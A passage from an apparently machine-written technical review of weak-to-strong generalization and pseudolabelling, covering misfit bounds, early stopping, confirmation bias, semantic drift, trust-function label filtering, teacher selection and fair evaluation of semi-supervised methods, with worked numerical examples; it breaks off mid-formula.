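The calculation also used true labels, both to measure the teacher's error rate and to train a model that checked whether each paraphrase had kept its class. Someone without true labels couldn't have predicted these results. The theory distinguished correctly between the two classes, but two classes in one collection are a small test.

On the reviews that the teacher left unlabelled, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative reviews, where the bound was 37%, and 29% for positive ones, where the bound was 33%. Averaged over the five runs, the student got 81.8% of all test reviews right. The same kind of classifier trained on true labels got 89.4% right, so SentenceBERT's output already contained most of the information it needed.

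### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Another theory requires no neighbourhoods. It relies on there being some functions that the student can't represent, which ideally include the teacher's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a model that predicts a number, such as how easily a chemical dissolves in water, and measure error by the mean squared difference from the truth. Their term "misfit" means the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's after training. They prove that

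student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the student and none about the teacher. First, the student can represent the true function. Second, the set of functions it can choose from is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer. Third, training finds the function in this set that is closest to the teacher's over all possible inputs, which in practice requires plenty of data.

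Suppose the student must predict the ratings of two films that look identical to it. Both deserve a 6, but the teacher gives them 5 and 9. The student must give both the same rating, and the closest it can get to the teacher's ratings is 7. The teacher's mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the misfit between student and teacher is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the student's error is 5 − 4 = 1. If the films deserved 5 and 9 instead, the student would still predict 7 and have a misfit of 4, but the teacher would be perfect and the student would be worse. The theorem doesn't apply in that case because the student can't represent the true ratings.

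The proof is geometric. Each function is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between the functions. The functions available to the student form a convex region that contains the true function, and the teacher usually lies outside it. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher.

If the student moves a little way from there towards the truth, convexity keeps it inside the region, so it can't get any closer to the teacher. The angle at the student between the directions to the teacher and to the truth must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Rearranging the terms gives the inequality above.

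Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the true function. If the student's best available function has error ε, the bound rises by a term of order √ε. For example, if ε is 0.01, this term is about 0.1 times a constant, which could easily cancel a gain of 0.08. Another term accounts for the limited number of pseudolabels.

In simulations, the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. Charikar and colleagues then used each of eight small networks to teach a larger one to predict lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fats. They ranked the teachers by the teacher's error minus the misfit, and the teacher with the lowest value produced the most accurate student. Under the simple inequality, a student's error should be no higher than this value, but all eight students had higher errors, presumably because they couldn't fully represent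 the truth. The most accurate student's error was 1.07, for example, and the value for that pair was 0.90. The ranking was still useful, although calculating a teacher's error requires true labels.

A large misfit can also mean that the student is worse than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles in their simulations, so that the better model taught the worse one, the misfit was roughly the amount by which the student fell short of its teacher. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each, which left the eight-layer student with worse features than its two-layer teacher. A large misfit is therefore a sign of improvement only if there is some other reason to think that the student's features are better.

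### Extending the result to classification

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy rather than squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes both squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probability distributions. The KL divergence differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student. Bregman divergences obey a version of Pythagoras's theorem, so the proof is much the same. Under similar assumptions, the student's cross-entropy with the truth is at most the teacher's cross-entropy minus the KL divergence from student to teacher.

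This guarantee requires training the student with a KL divergence that takes the student's probabilities as its first argument. Ordinary training puts them second, and the order changes the divergence's value. The theorem also requires the set of possible students to be convex, but the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of *k* classifiers on the student's fixed features, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

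They tried this with *k* = 100, using the smallest GPT-2 model to teach three larger ones on four language datasets. Larger students disagreed more with the teacher and had lower test loss. The same pattern appeared when AlexNet taught two stronger image models.

The misfit was consistently larger than the gain, though, while under the theorem the gain should be at least as large as the misfit, apart from the error term. Even students trained on true labels had a substantial loss, so they evidently couldn't represent the truth. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured the errors against the best student trained on true labels instead of against the truth, misfit and gain matched much better. The guarantee also concerns loss, so the student won't necessarily choose the right class more often.

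*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses the same family of measures but examines randomness in the teacher. In its analysis, the student improves if it comes close to an average over possible teachers, because many of their individual mistakes would cancel out in that average.

### Limited training and limited data

The misfit theorem assumes that the student fits the teacher's labels as closely as it can. Real training may stop earlier, or use too few pseudolabels to determine how the teacher would label other inputs. Theorists study these cases in linear models and random-feature networks, whose errors they can calculate. A random-feature network has a fixed first layer of random units, and training adjusts only the weights that combine their outputs.

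In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai study an extreme case in which the teacher's labels approach random guessing as the problem grows. They found that, depending on the conditions, the student either ends up guessing too or generalizes successfully. A student can learn something even from nearly random labels if their errors are scattered, because a faint signal adds up over many examples. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, without much harm to its predictions on new inputs. This can happen in models with far more weights than training examples, because such a model can fit the wrong labels using features that have little effect on its other predictions.

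*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can outperform its teacher by being larger, without any pretraining. The teacher has few random units but unlimited data, so its only errors come from what its units can't represent. The student has many more units, enough to copy the teacher completely, errors included, so it outperforms the teacher only if training stops early.

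A small calculation shows how stopping early can help. Suppose the true function is a single pattern of size 1, and the teacher's mean squared error is 0.1. In a best approximation, the missing fraction of the pattern equals the squared error, so the teacher's best approximation contains 0.9 of the true pattern. It also contains unwanted patterns with a combined size of 0.3, because 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1. Suppose also that the student learns the true pattern 100 times faster than the unwanted ones, as it might if its features represent the true pattern much more strongly.

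When the student has learned 99.3% of the true pattern in the teacher's labels, it has learned only 4.9% of the unwanted patterns. At that point, its error is about 0.011, roughly a ninth of the teacher's. If it trains 100 times longer, it learns 99.3% of the unwanted patterns too, and its error rises to 0.099.

Even with perfect timing, the student can't recover the missing tenth of the true pattern, because the teacher's labels don't contain it, so its error can't fall below 0.1² = 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for their random-feature setting. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that a student can reach it, with an error that scales as the square of the teacher's. In such cases, the student's relative improvement over its teacher is largest when the teacher is already quite good.

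### Faster improvement with more data

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, gave both the teacher and the student limited data and studied how quickly their errors fall as the data grow. If the error is proportional to *n*^−0.25, where *n* is the number of examples, halving it takes 16 times as much data. With *n*^−0.5, it takes 4 times as much. Given enough data, a better exponent therefore reduces the error much more than a fixed percentage improvement does.

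Both models used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Whether the student could improve the exponent depended on what was wrong with the teacher:

- If the teacher already had the best settings, the student couldn't improve the exponent.
- If the teacher's error came mostly from fitting noise, a student of the right size and with the right penalty could always improve it.
- If the teacher's error came mostly from oversimplifying the true function, the student could improve it in some cases.

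The student could sometimes reach the best possible exponent even when the teacher's error didn't fall at all with more data. This can happen because a teacher that fits noise may still have learned the right function, and the student's penalty can remove much of the noise. Much of the gain therefore comes from making up for the teacher's bad tuning, so there is less to gain from training a student on the labels of a well-tuned teacher.

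### A student with no advantage

In the models described so far, the student has some advantage over its teacher, such as more units, better inputs or a better penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed all of these. Their teacher and student are linear models with the same inputs and training rule, and no penalty on their weights. Both train until they fit their labels exactly. The student can still beat its teacher, but only for some numbers of pseudolabels.

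Suppose each model has 1,000 weights. A student trained on 1,000 pseudolabels generally has enough equations to determine all the teacher's weights, so it becomes an exact copy. With 300 pseudolabels, many sets of weights fit the labels, and training selects the smallest. The student then keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that those 300 inputs reveal. If that part contains most of the true signal and little of the noise, the student will be more accurate than the teacher. With very few pseudolabels, the student loses too much of the signal.

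The range that works depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions. It can be a single interval, or two intervals with a gap between them where the student does worse than its teacher. In practice, one would have to find the right number by testing on true labels, since the formula for the range requires facts about the data that nobody normally knows.

Zeinalpour and Najafi then gave the student more random features than the teacher. If there are fewer pseudolabels than features, the number of pseudolabels again has to lie within a limited range. If there are fewer features than pseudolabels, the student needs a minimum number of features, and more pseudolabels help. They conclude that the scarcer resource filters out the teacher's errors, and that adding more of the other only reduces random variation.

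### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these explanations are compatible. Each gives sufficient conditions for a gain in one kind of model, and several could hold at once when a large language model trains on weak labels. For example, a pretrained student might have better features than its teacher, treat paraphrases alike, and be trained with early stopping.

The expansion bounds and the misfit theorem seem to conflict on whether the student should disagree with its teacher. When the student disagrees more, the expansion bounds allow it a higher error rate, whereas the misfit theorem guarantees a lower error rate. But the best outcome is the same in both. A perfect student disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so its disagreement equals the teacher's error.

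The difference is which side of this point the student is on. Under Blum and Mitchell's independence assumption, the student can't learn the teacher's mistakes, so any disagreement beyond the teacher's error rate comes from the student's own mistakes. Under the misfit theorem's assumptions, disagreement can't exceed the teacher's error, and a student that disagrees less has copied more mistakes. In the film-review test, the student disagreed with 12% of the labels on negative reviews, where the teacher was wrong on 11%. That is close to ideal, but you can't tell that from the total alone, because a student could also disagree with 12% of the labels by rejecting correct ones.

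The theories also differ on how many pseudolabels to use. Wu and colleagues generally find that more are better once the student has the right penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi find that too many can eliminate the gain, because their student has no penalty and limiting the number of labels has the same effect as one. Someone who sees accuracy fall as pseudolabels increase could therefore use fewer or strengthen the penalty.

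There is a similar disagreement about students with more weights than training examples. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite work by Moniri and Hassani arguing that, without a penalty, such a student loses useful information from the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi agree that it loses information but show that the lost part can be mostly noise.

### When the student can fit every mistake

Lang and colleagues also trained a student whose only input was which words a review contained. It learned to reproduce the teacher's rule exactly by giving "incredible" and "horrible" large weights. On the reviews the teacher had labelled, its accuracy was identical to the teacher's in both classes. It classified all the other reviews as negative, and its overall accuracy was 50.1%. The student using SentenceBERT's output was trained on the same labels but couldn't fit the rule as closely, and its overall accuracy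 was 81.8%.

The misfit theorem has the same implication. If the student can represent the teacher's function exactly, the best fit is a perfect copy, and both the misfit and the guaranteed gain are zero. The GPT-2 experiments, in which larger students disagreed more with their teacher, are consistent with this because those students could change only the small classifiers on top of their fixed features. The larger students' better features made the true classes easier to separate, without necessarily making the teacher's mistakes easier to fit.

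Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights and removes much of this protection. A large language model can probably fit nearly any set of labels if it trains for long enough, so any gain must come from learning the right answers before the wrong ones, as in the early-stopping results. This fits with the early drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw when the gap between teacher and student was wide. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite similar evidence from a large 2025 study of distillation by Busbridge and colleagues. In that study, students began to overfit to their teachers beyond a certain number of teacher-labelled examples, and the gain shrank towards zero even when the student was far more capable.

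None of the theories can yet predict the point at which a real language model will beat its teacher. Most assume that the student's features stay fixed, which lets them treat it as a linear model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a two-layer image network that learns its own features from a linear teacher's labels, but this network is still much simpler than a pretrained model with billions of weights.

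## Finding and limiting the errors a student inherits

No theory can yet predict how well a particular student will do, so anyone who trains on pseudolabels has to look for inherited errors as they appear. Some show up as overconfidence or lopsided predictions, but others can be found only by comparing the student's answers with true labels.

### Growing certainty about mistakes

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured confirmation bias on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They trained a network on true labels for ten epochs, then used it to label the remaining images. After every epoch, they used the network's latest soft predictions as the pseudolabels for the next epoch.

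One study measured how sure a network was of its mistakes by averaging, over every image it got wrong, the cross-entropy between an even split over the ten classes and the network's prediction. This cross-entropy is 2.3 if the network is undecided, 4.2 if it gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, and 6.2 if it gives one class 0.991 and the others 0.001 each. With plain pseudolabelling, the average rose sharply during training.

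Part of the cause is that few of the labels are true. With 500 true labels and 44,500 pseudolabels, a random batch of 100 images contains about one true label, and the pseudolabels together have 89 times as much weight in the loss as the true labels. Arazo and colleagues put at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch, which cuts the ratio to about 5 to 1. Giving each true label more weight would have the same effect on the loss, but repeating the images corrects the network in frequent small steps instead of occasional large ones.

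Their other remedy was mixup, which blends random pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. Training on these blended labels makes the network's predictions less confident. The table shows error rates on held-out images.

| Training | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudolabels | 52.4% | 11.4% |
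| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, plain pseudolabelling was probably worse than no pseudolabelling. A network trained on those labels alone had an error rate of 43.6%, although it also had the benefit of dropout and extra image distortions. With 4,000 labels, a random batch already contains about nine true labels, and raising the minimum number per batch to 16 made little difference. With 500 labels and mixup, raising the minimum to 64 pushed the error rate back up to 19.4%.

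The remedies also depend on the network. The same recipe gave an error rate of 29.5% with another common design, the Wide ResNet. Light dropout cut this to 14.1%, but stronger dropout gave 30.6%. Someone with only 500 labels would have trouble finding the right setting, and Arazo and colleagues used 5,000 extra labelled images to study their settings.

With dropout and extra distortions, their original network reached 8.8%, compared with 27.5% for Mean Teacher. They reported the score from the best epoch, which slightly overstates the method's performance. FixMatch beat this result within a year, but it also keeps true labels well represented, with one labelled image for every seven unlabelled ones. According to *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch* (2022), most recent methods repeat labelled images in this way, but the researchers who developed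 them had not studied the effect.

### One class taking over

Early in training, when most predictions are wrong, a network can lower its loss by giving every image the same class. Arazo and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty that compares the network's average prediction with the expected share of each class:

*R* = Σ *p*ⱼ log(*p*ⱼ / *h*ⱼ)

Here *p*ⱼ is the expected share of class *j* and *h*ⱼ is the average probability that the network gives it. With two equally common classes, the penalty is zero if the average prediction is split evenly, 0.51 if it is split 90% to 10%, and 1.61 if it is split 99% to 1%.

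The penalty mattered most when the loss also rewarded confidence, as entropy minimization does. With 500 labels and a confidence weight of 0.8, the error rate was 60.8% when the class penalty had a weight of 0.1, and 14.7% when it had a weight of 0.8. With a confidence weight of 2 and a class penalty of 0.1, the error rate was 84.0%, not far from the 90% that guessing would give. Putting everything in one class is probably the easiest way for a network to be confident about everything. (Burns and colleagues' confidence loss needs its moving cut-off for much the same reason.)

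Arazo and colleagues assumed that all classes were equally common, which was true of their data. But if 10% of e-mails are spam, a program that labels half of all the e-mails as spam to match an even split will mislabel at least 40% of them. The expected share of each class should come from a random labelled sample instead.

### Lists that drift

A program that collects facts from the web can gradually accumulate errors. It might start with a few names of sports, learn phrases that often surround them, use those phrases to find more names, and then use the new names to find more phrases. One bad phrase brings in a batch of wrong names, and these make other bad phrases look reliable. Researchers call this semantic drift. The list stays internally consistent, so the program's own scores may not reveal the errors.

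Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009), in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*, tried to prevent drift by growing many lists at once. Their program, later known as the Coupled Pattern Learner, covered 16 categories such as "city" and "athlete" and 14 relations such as "plays for". It used 514 million sentences from the web. Each category began with 10 to 20 examples and five phrases, and in each round the program could add up to 100 entries and five phrases to each list.

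The program used its lists to constrain one another in two main ways. Most categories were mutually exclusive, so when the program added "Boston" to the list of cities, it also used the name as a negative example for scientists. It also checked types, accepting a pair of names for "plays for" only if it had classified the first as an athlete and the second as a sports team. To measure precision, a judge checked 30 random entries from each list without knowing which version of the program had produced them.

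| Version | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 92% | 83% | 84% |
| Lists don't share new examples | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| No type checks | 74% | 68% | 62% |

After five rounds, the full program led the version without type checks by 18 points and the version without shared examples by 6. After 15 rounds, it led them by 22 and 20 points. Without shared examples, the precision of the list of sports fell from 90% after five rounds to 27% after 15, compared with 97% for the full program. Type checks helped almost exclusively with relations. After 15 rounds, all 30 sampled "plays for" pairs were right with type checks, compared with none of 30 without them.

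The constraints seem to have kept out wrong entries without excluding many correct ones. The full program's category lists averaged 970 entries and 83% precision, while the lists that didn't share examples averaged 1,337 entries and 63% precision. Multiplying these averages gives a rough count of about 800 correct entries per list in both cases.

Coupling failed when a category drifted toward words that no other list covered. "Hobby" picked up the phrase "the types of" and became a list of plural nouns, with 20% precision. "Economic sector" drifted into academic subjects such as political science. Carlson and colleagues expected more categories to fix this by supplying more negative examples. That seems likely for economic sectors, where a list of academic subjects would have helped, but someone has to work out which lists to add.

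Like Yarowsky's document check and the second view in co-training, the constraints add information that the growing list can't distort by itself. Raising the confidence threshold would help less, because once the list has drifted, wrong entries can get very high confidence scores.

### How much a strong student copies

In the weak-to-strong setting, the student's accuracy can fall before it has seen any example twice. This often happened in the experiments of Burns and colleagues when the student was much more capable than the teacher. The student is learning the teacher's labelling patterns, including its systematic errors, rather than memorizing particular examples as in ordinary overfitting. Training on more new examples therefore makes it reproduce those patterns more closely.

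Stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, compared with training to the end. These gains are slightly too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. The larger problem is that finding the peak requires the true labels that the method is meant to do without.

Stopping when the student best matches held-out weak labels requires no true labels, but on the language tasks it left PGR about 10 points below the peak found using true labels. Copying the teacher's mistakes improves the match, so this method tends to stop training too late. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the shortfall was about 15 points with plain fine-tuning and only about 5 with the confidence loss. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes,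 from bounds on the student's error, that the student should not train too long on weak labels.

Burns and colleagues also measured imitation, as the share of test questions on which student and teacher gave the same answer. If the teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must give the same wrong answer as the teacher on at least 10%, a third of the teacher's mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often well above the teacher's accuracy. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mostly on questions that the teacher got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the teacher's.

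Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they trained on the same labels and had more capacity to copy the mistakes. This is consistent with accuracy falling during training when the gap between teacher and student is wide, because a large student may begin with very few of the teacher's mistakes, learn some of them, and still end up with fewer than a small student has.

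One explanation is that a weak model's errors are hard for a stronger one to learn from limited data. In early experiments with different kinds of label errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. This is encouraging when the teacher is a small model but less so when it is a person, because future models trained on large amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would answer, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may make the problem look easier than it will be.

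A student's answers can also repeat the weak model's mistakes while its activations hold more accurate information. Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the student's final activations, using true labels. Across a set of language tasks, these classifiers averaged 72% accuracy before any fine-tuning and 78% after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, and a small number of true labels might be enough to extract them.

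### Choosing which labels to trust

Another way to limit copying is to remove wrong labels before training. But a weak teacher is right mostly on easy questions, so filtering leaves mostly easy questions to train on. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that simple filtering left students weak on hard questions. It proposes a two-stage method that improves both the labels and the questions. On two mathematics benchmarks, this method raised PGR significantly, to as much as 100% for some models.

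Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a more elaborate filter, which they call a trust function, for chess and multiple-choice questions. A small network scores each of the teacher's answers using the teacher's last-layer activations at the answer's final word or word fragment, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

In a test on chess moves, the filter scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 96% of the time. This fell to 74% when the filter used activations from the end of the question instead of the end of the answer. The filter also needs a fair number of labelled examples. The rate was 76% with 100 examples, 84% with 1,000 and 96% with 50,000.

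On multiple-choice questions, filtering made a much bigger difference for OLMo2-13B, whose teacher got only 43.1% right, than for Qwen3-14B. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five tests.

| Weak labels selected by | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random choice | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Teacher's confidence | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Teacher's confidence, after it sees five solved examples | 77.9% | 86.5% |
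| Agreement between two teachers | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels instead | 81.2% | 87.0% |

These averages probably overstate how well the filter would do on a new test. For the OLMo teacher, it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly on three of the five tests, but only moderately on the other two, where it scored the right answer higher 78% and 69% of the time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had trained the filter on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions whose usual training file includes questions from those three tests, so the filter may have seen many of the same questions with their answers.

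The results were more mixed elsewhere. In competition mathematics, where the teacher solved 4.3% of the problems, Qwen3-4B improved from 10.9% to 22.0% with filtered labels, compared with 19.6% with random labels and 22.9% with true labels. In chess, OLMo2-13B reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with true labels.

The chess filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but easier puzzles alone didn't help the larger students. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on puzzles with the filter's mix of difficulty but about as many wrong labels as a random selection, it scored 35.9%, compared with 38.1% when trained on random puzzles and 44.1% when trained on the filter's selection. Of the moves the filter kept that counted as errors because they differed from the official solution, 66% still led to a forced win.

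Someone using a trust function also has to decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a small labelled sample from the target task and using the lowest score threshold that passes

(share of wrong labels in the sample) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*) ≤ acceptable error rate

where *n* is the number of sampled labels above the threshold and δ is the accepted risk of being misled. If 4% of 500 labels are wrong and δ is 0.05, the left side is 9.5%, which passes a limit of 10%. With only 100 labels and the same 4%, it is 16.2%, which doesn't. In their test with a 10% limit, this kept 16% of the labels, and the actual error rate stayed under the limit. The guarantee is for a single threshold fixed in advance, so trying many of them weakens it.

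Trust functions worked on new tasks with the same format as the one they were trained on, but worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

### The best teacher may not be the most accurate

Filtering assumes that somebody has already chosen a teacher. The obvious choice is the one with the fewest errors, but Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, argue that what counts is how much of a teacher's error is left after it has passed through the student's training. For squared error and a student that finds the closest fit it can represent,

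student's error = *A* + (the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent)

where *A* is the error the student would have with true labels. The rest of the teacher's error disappears, because the student has no way to reproduce it.

The two films from the misfit example show how this can reverse a ranking. The films look identical to the student, so it has to give them the same rating, and both deserve a 6. *A* is therefore zero. Suppose there are three possible teachers:

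| Teacher | Teacher's ratings | Teacher's error | Student's rating | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 and 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 7.5 and 7.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Cal | 10 and 5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 |

Ben is the most accurate teacher, but Ann's student is the best because Ann's errors partly cancel when the student averages them, while Ben's student inherits all of Ben's errors. Choosing the teacher whose student improves on them the most would also be a mistake, since Cal's student gains the most only because Cal is so inaccurate.

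Li and Cai give a similar example with two situations. The teachers' average error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent.

Unlabelled examples can't show which teacher is best, however many there are. If both films deserved an 8, Ben's student would do better than Ann's, but every teacher and student would give the same ratings as before. Comparing teachers with one another also can't reveal an error they all share, such as rating horror films two points too low.

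A few true labels can settle it, though. Li and Cai consider students that are linear in their labels, such as a ridge regression on fixed features. Training such a student on a blend of several teachers' labels gives the same result as blending separately trained students. One can therefore train a student for each teacher and use the true labels only to choose the blend. The expected extra error from choosing an imperfect blend is at most

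*v*²*d* / *n*

where *n* is the number of true labels, *v*² is a bound on their mean squared distance from a known starting guess, and *d* is at most one less than the number of teachers. With five teachers, *v*² = 1 and 100 true labels, the extra error is at most 0.04. The size of the student doesn't enter the formula.

Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data, so it is unknown how often a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to the student in practice. In one constructed set of teachers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. The formulas don't apply to fully fine-tuned language models, because the predictions of these models are not linear in their training labels. Training one student per teacher and comparing the students on true labels would still work, but it would take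 more compute.

### Mistakes that teacher and student share

Evidence from language models also suggests that the match between teacher and student matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of model similarity based on how much two models' mistakes overlap. It found that complementary knowledge, where each model has knowledge the other lacks, plays a crucial role in weak-to-strong gains.

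The measure corrects for chance agreement, because two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, they share half of their mistakes. A simple correction divides the extra agreement by the maximum possible extra agreement, which gives (90 − 82) / (100 − 82) = 0.44. The published version also uses the probabilities the models assign to their answers.

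A student's mistakes are harder to correct when the teacher makes them too, because the teacher's labels match the student's wrong answers. Suppose the teacher gets 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the student gets 100 wrong before training on the teacher's labels. If their errors are independent, about 20 of the student's mistakes get a wrong label, and the labels could correct the other 80. If the teacher shares 80 of the student's mistakes, the labels could correct only 20. Comparing the two models won't reveal the 80 shared mistakes, because both models give the same answer, and a filter that keeps labels on which they agree would keep all 80 wrong labels.

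For the same reason, a second teacher isn't a reliable check. In the multiple-choice tests above, keeping only the labels on which two weak teachers agreed raised OLMo2-13B's score by two points compared with choosing labels at random, but lowered Qwen3-14B's by about a point. The two teachers may have made the same mistakes, or agreed mainly on questions too easy to be useful.

*Great Models Think Alike* found that language models grading other models' answers gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If a judge with this bias selects the pseudolabels, it may let through mistakes it would have made itself.

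### Symptoms, tests and remedies

Most of the tests below need some true labels, but a few hundred are often enough to reveal a large problem. It is best to keep these labels out of training and to save a separate set for the final score.

| Symptom | Test | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The student grows surer of wrong answers | Track its confidence on held-out examples that it gets wrong | More true labels per batch, mixup, light dropout |
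| One class crowds out the others | Compare predicted class shares with a random labelled sample | A penalty on the average prediction, or quotas |
| A growing list drifts off its subject | Check about 30 random new entries every few rounds | Competing lists, type checks, withdrawing doubtful labels |
| Accuracy peaks and then falls within one pass | Score saved copies of the student on true labels | Stop earlier, or add the confidence loss |
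| The student agrees with its teacher more often than the teacher is right | Measure agreement on examples that the teacher got wrong | The confidence loss, or a filter such as a trust function |
| A student trained on filtered labels does badly on hard questions | Score easy and hard questions separately | Keep or add harder questions, with better labels |
| An accurate teacher produces a poor student | Train one student per teacher and compare them on true labels | Change teachers, or blend several |
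| Teacher and student agree on wrong answers | Check a random sample of the examples on which they agree | A teacher with different errors, or a check from outside both models |

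## Measuring what the weak labels added

A student's score can rise for reasons unrelated to its teacher's labels. Researchers may have spent longer tuning the new method than the old one, or the student may already have been able to do most of the task. To find out what the labels added, researchers have to compare the student with models that had the same advantages but weren't trained on those labels.

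### Equal tuning for every method

Researchers usually test semi-supervised methods by taking a fully labelled dataset and hiding most of the labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) argued that many such tests were unfair to the simplest alternative, which is to train only on the examples that still have labels. They reran five methods on one standard network, a Wide ResNet, and gave each method and the labels-only baseline 1,000 trials of automatic tuning. The table shows error rates on test images.

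| Training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | House numbers, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-Label | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model (consistency training) | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| The same, with entropy minimization | 13.13% | 5.35% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet, then labels only | 12.09% | No convincing result |

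Unlabelled images helped all five methods, but less than earlier papers had reported. In one earlier study on CIFAR-10, the Π-Model cut the error rate by 22 points, from 34.85% to 12.36%, compared with 4 points here. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, whose error rate fell by almost 15 points with a different network and proper tuning.

For the last row, Oliver and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labels. It beat every semi-supervised method, even though they hadn't tuned it for this purpose. ImageNet shares many classes with CIFAR-10, so they repeated the test without the 252 most similar classes. The error rate rose to 12.91%, about level with the best semi-supervised method. The approach needs a related labelled dataset, though, and it failed on house numbers.

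The choice of network mattered about as much. A larger, heavily regularized network reached 13.4% error on CIFAR-10 from the 4,000 labels alone. Anyone who had introduced that network together with a new pseudolabelling method could easily have credited the pseudolabels with the network's improvement.

### Unlabelled images from other classes

Hiding labels also guarantees that the unlabelled images belong to the right classes. In practice, someone who wants to recognise ten people might add a large collection of random faces, hardly any of which would belong to those ten people.

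To test unlabelled data that includes classes missing from the labelled set, Oliver and colleagues trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 labels for each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those were animals. When enough of the unlabelled images showed vehicles, adding them could make the network worse than training on the labelled images alone. A method that rewards confidence pushes the network to classify a truck as one of the six animals. The researchers didn't retune the methods for each mixture, so retuning might avoid some of the harm.

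More recent tests vary other kinds of mismatch. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (2024) describes a benchmark that discards all labelled examples of some classes, turns colour images grey, blanks out columns in tables and cuts texts short.

### How many labels the tuning used

In the usual test on house numbers, researchers trained on 1,000 labels but tuned their settings on about 7,000 others. Someone with 8,000 labels would probably use most of them for training.

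A small validation set makes tuning very unreliable. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, the number of labelled examples needed to measure an error rate to within *p*, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2*p*²)

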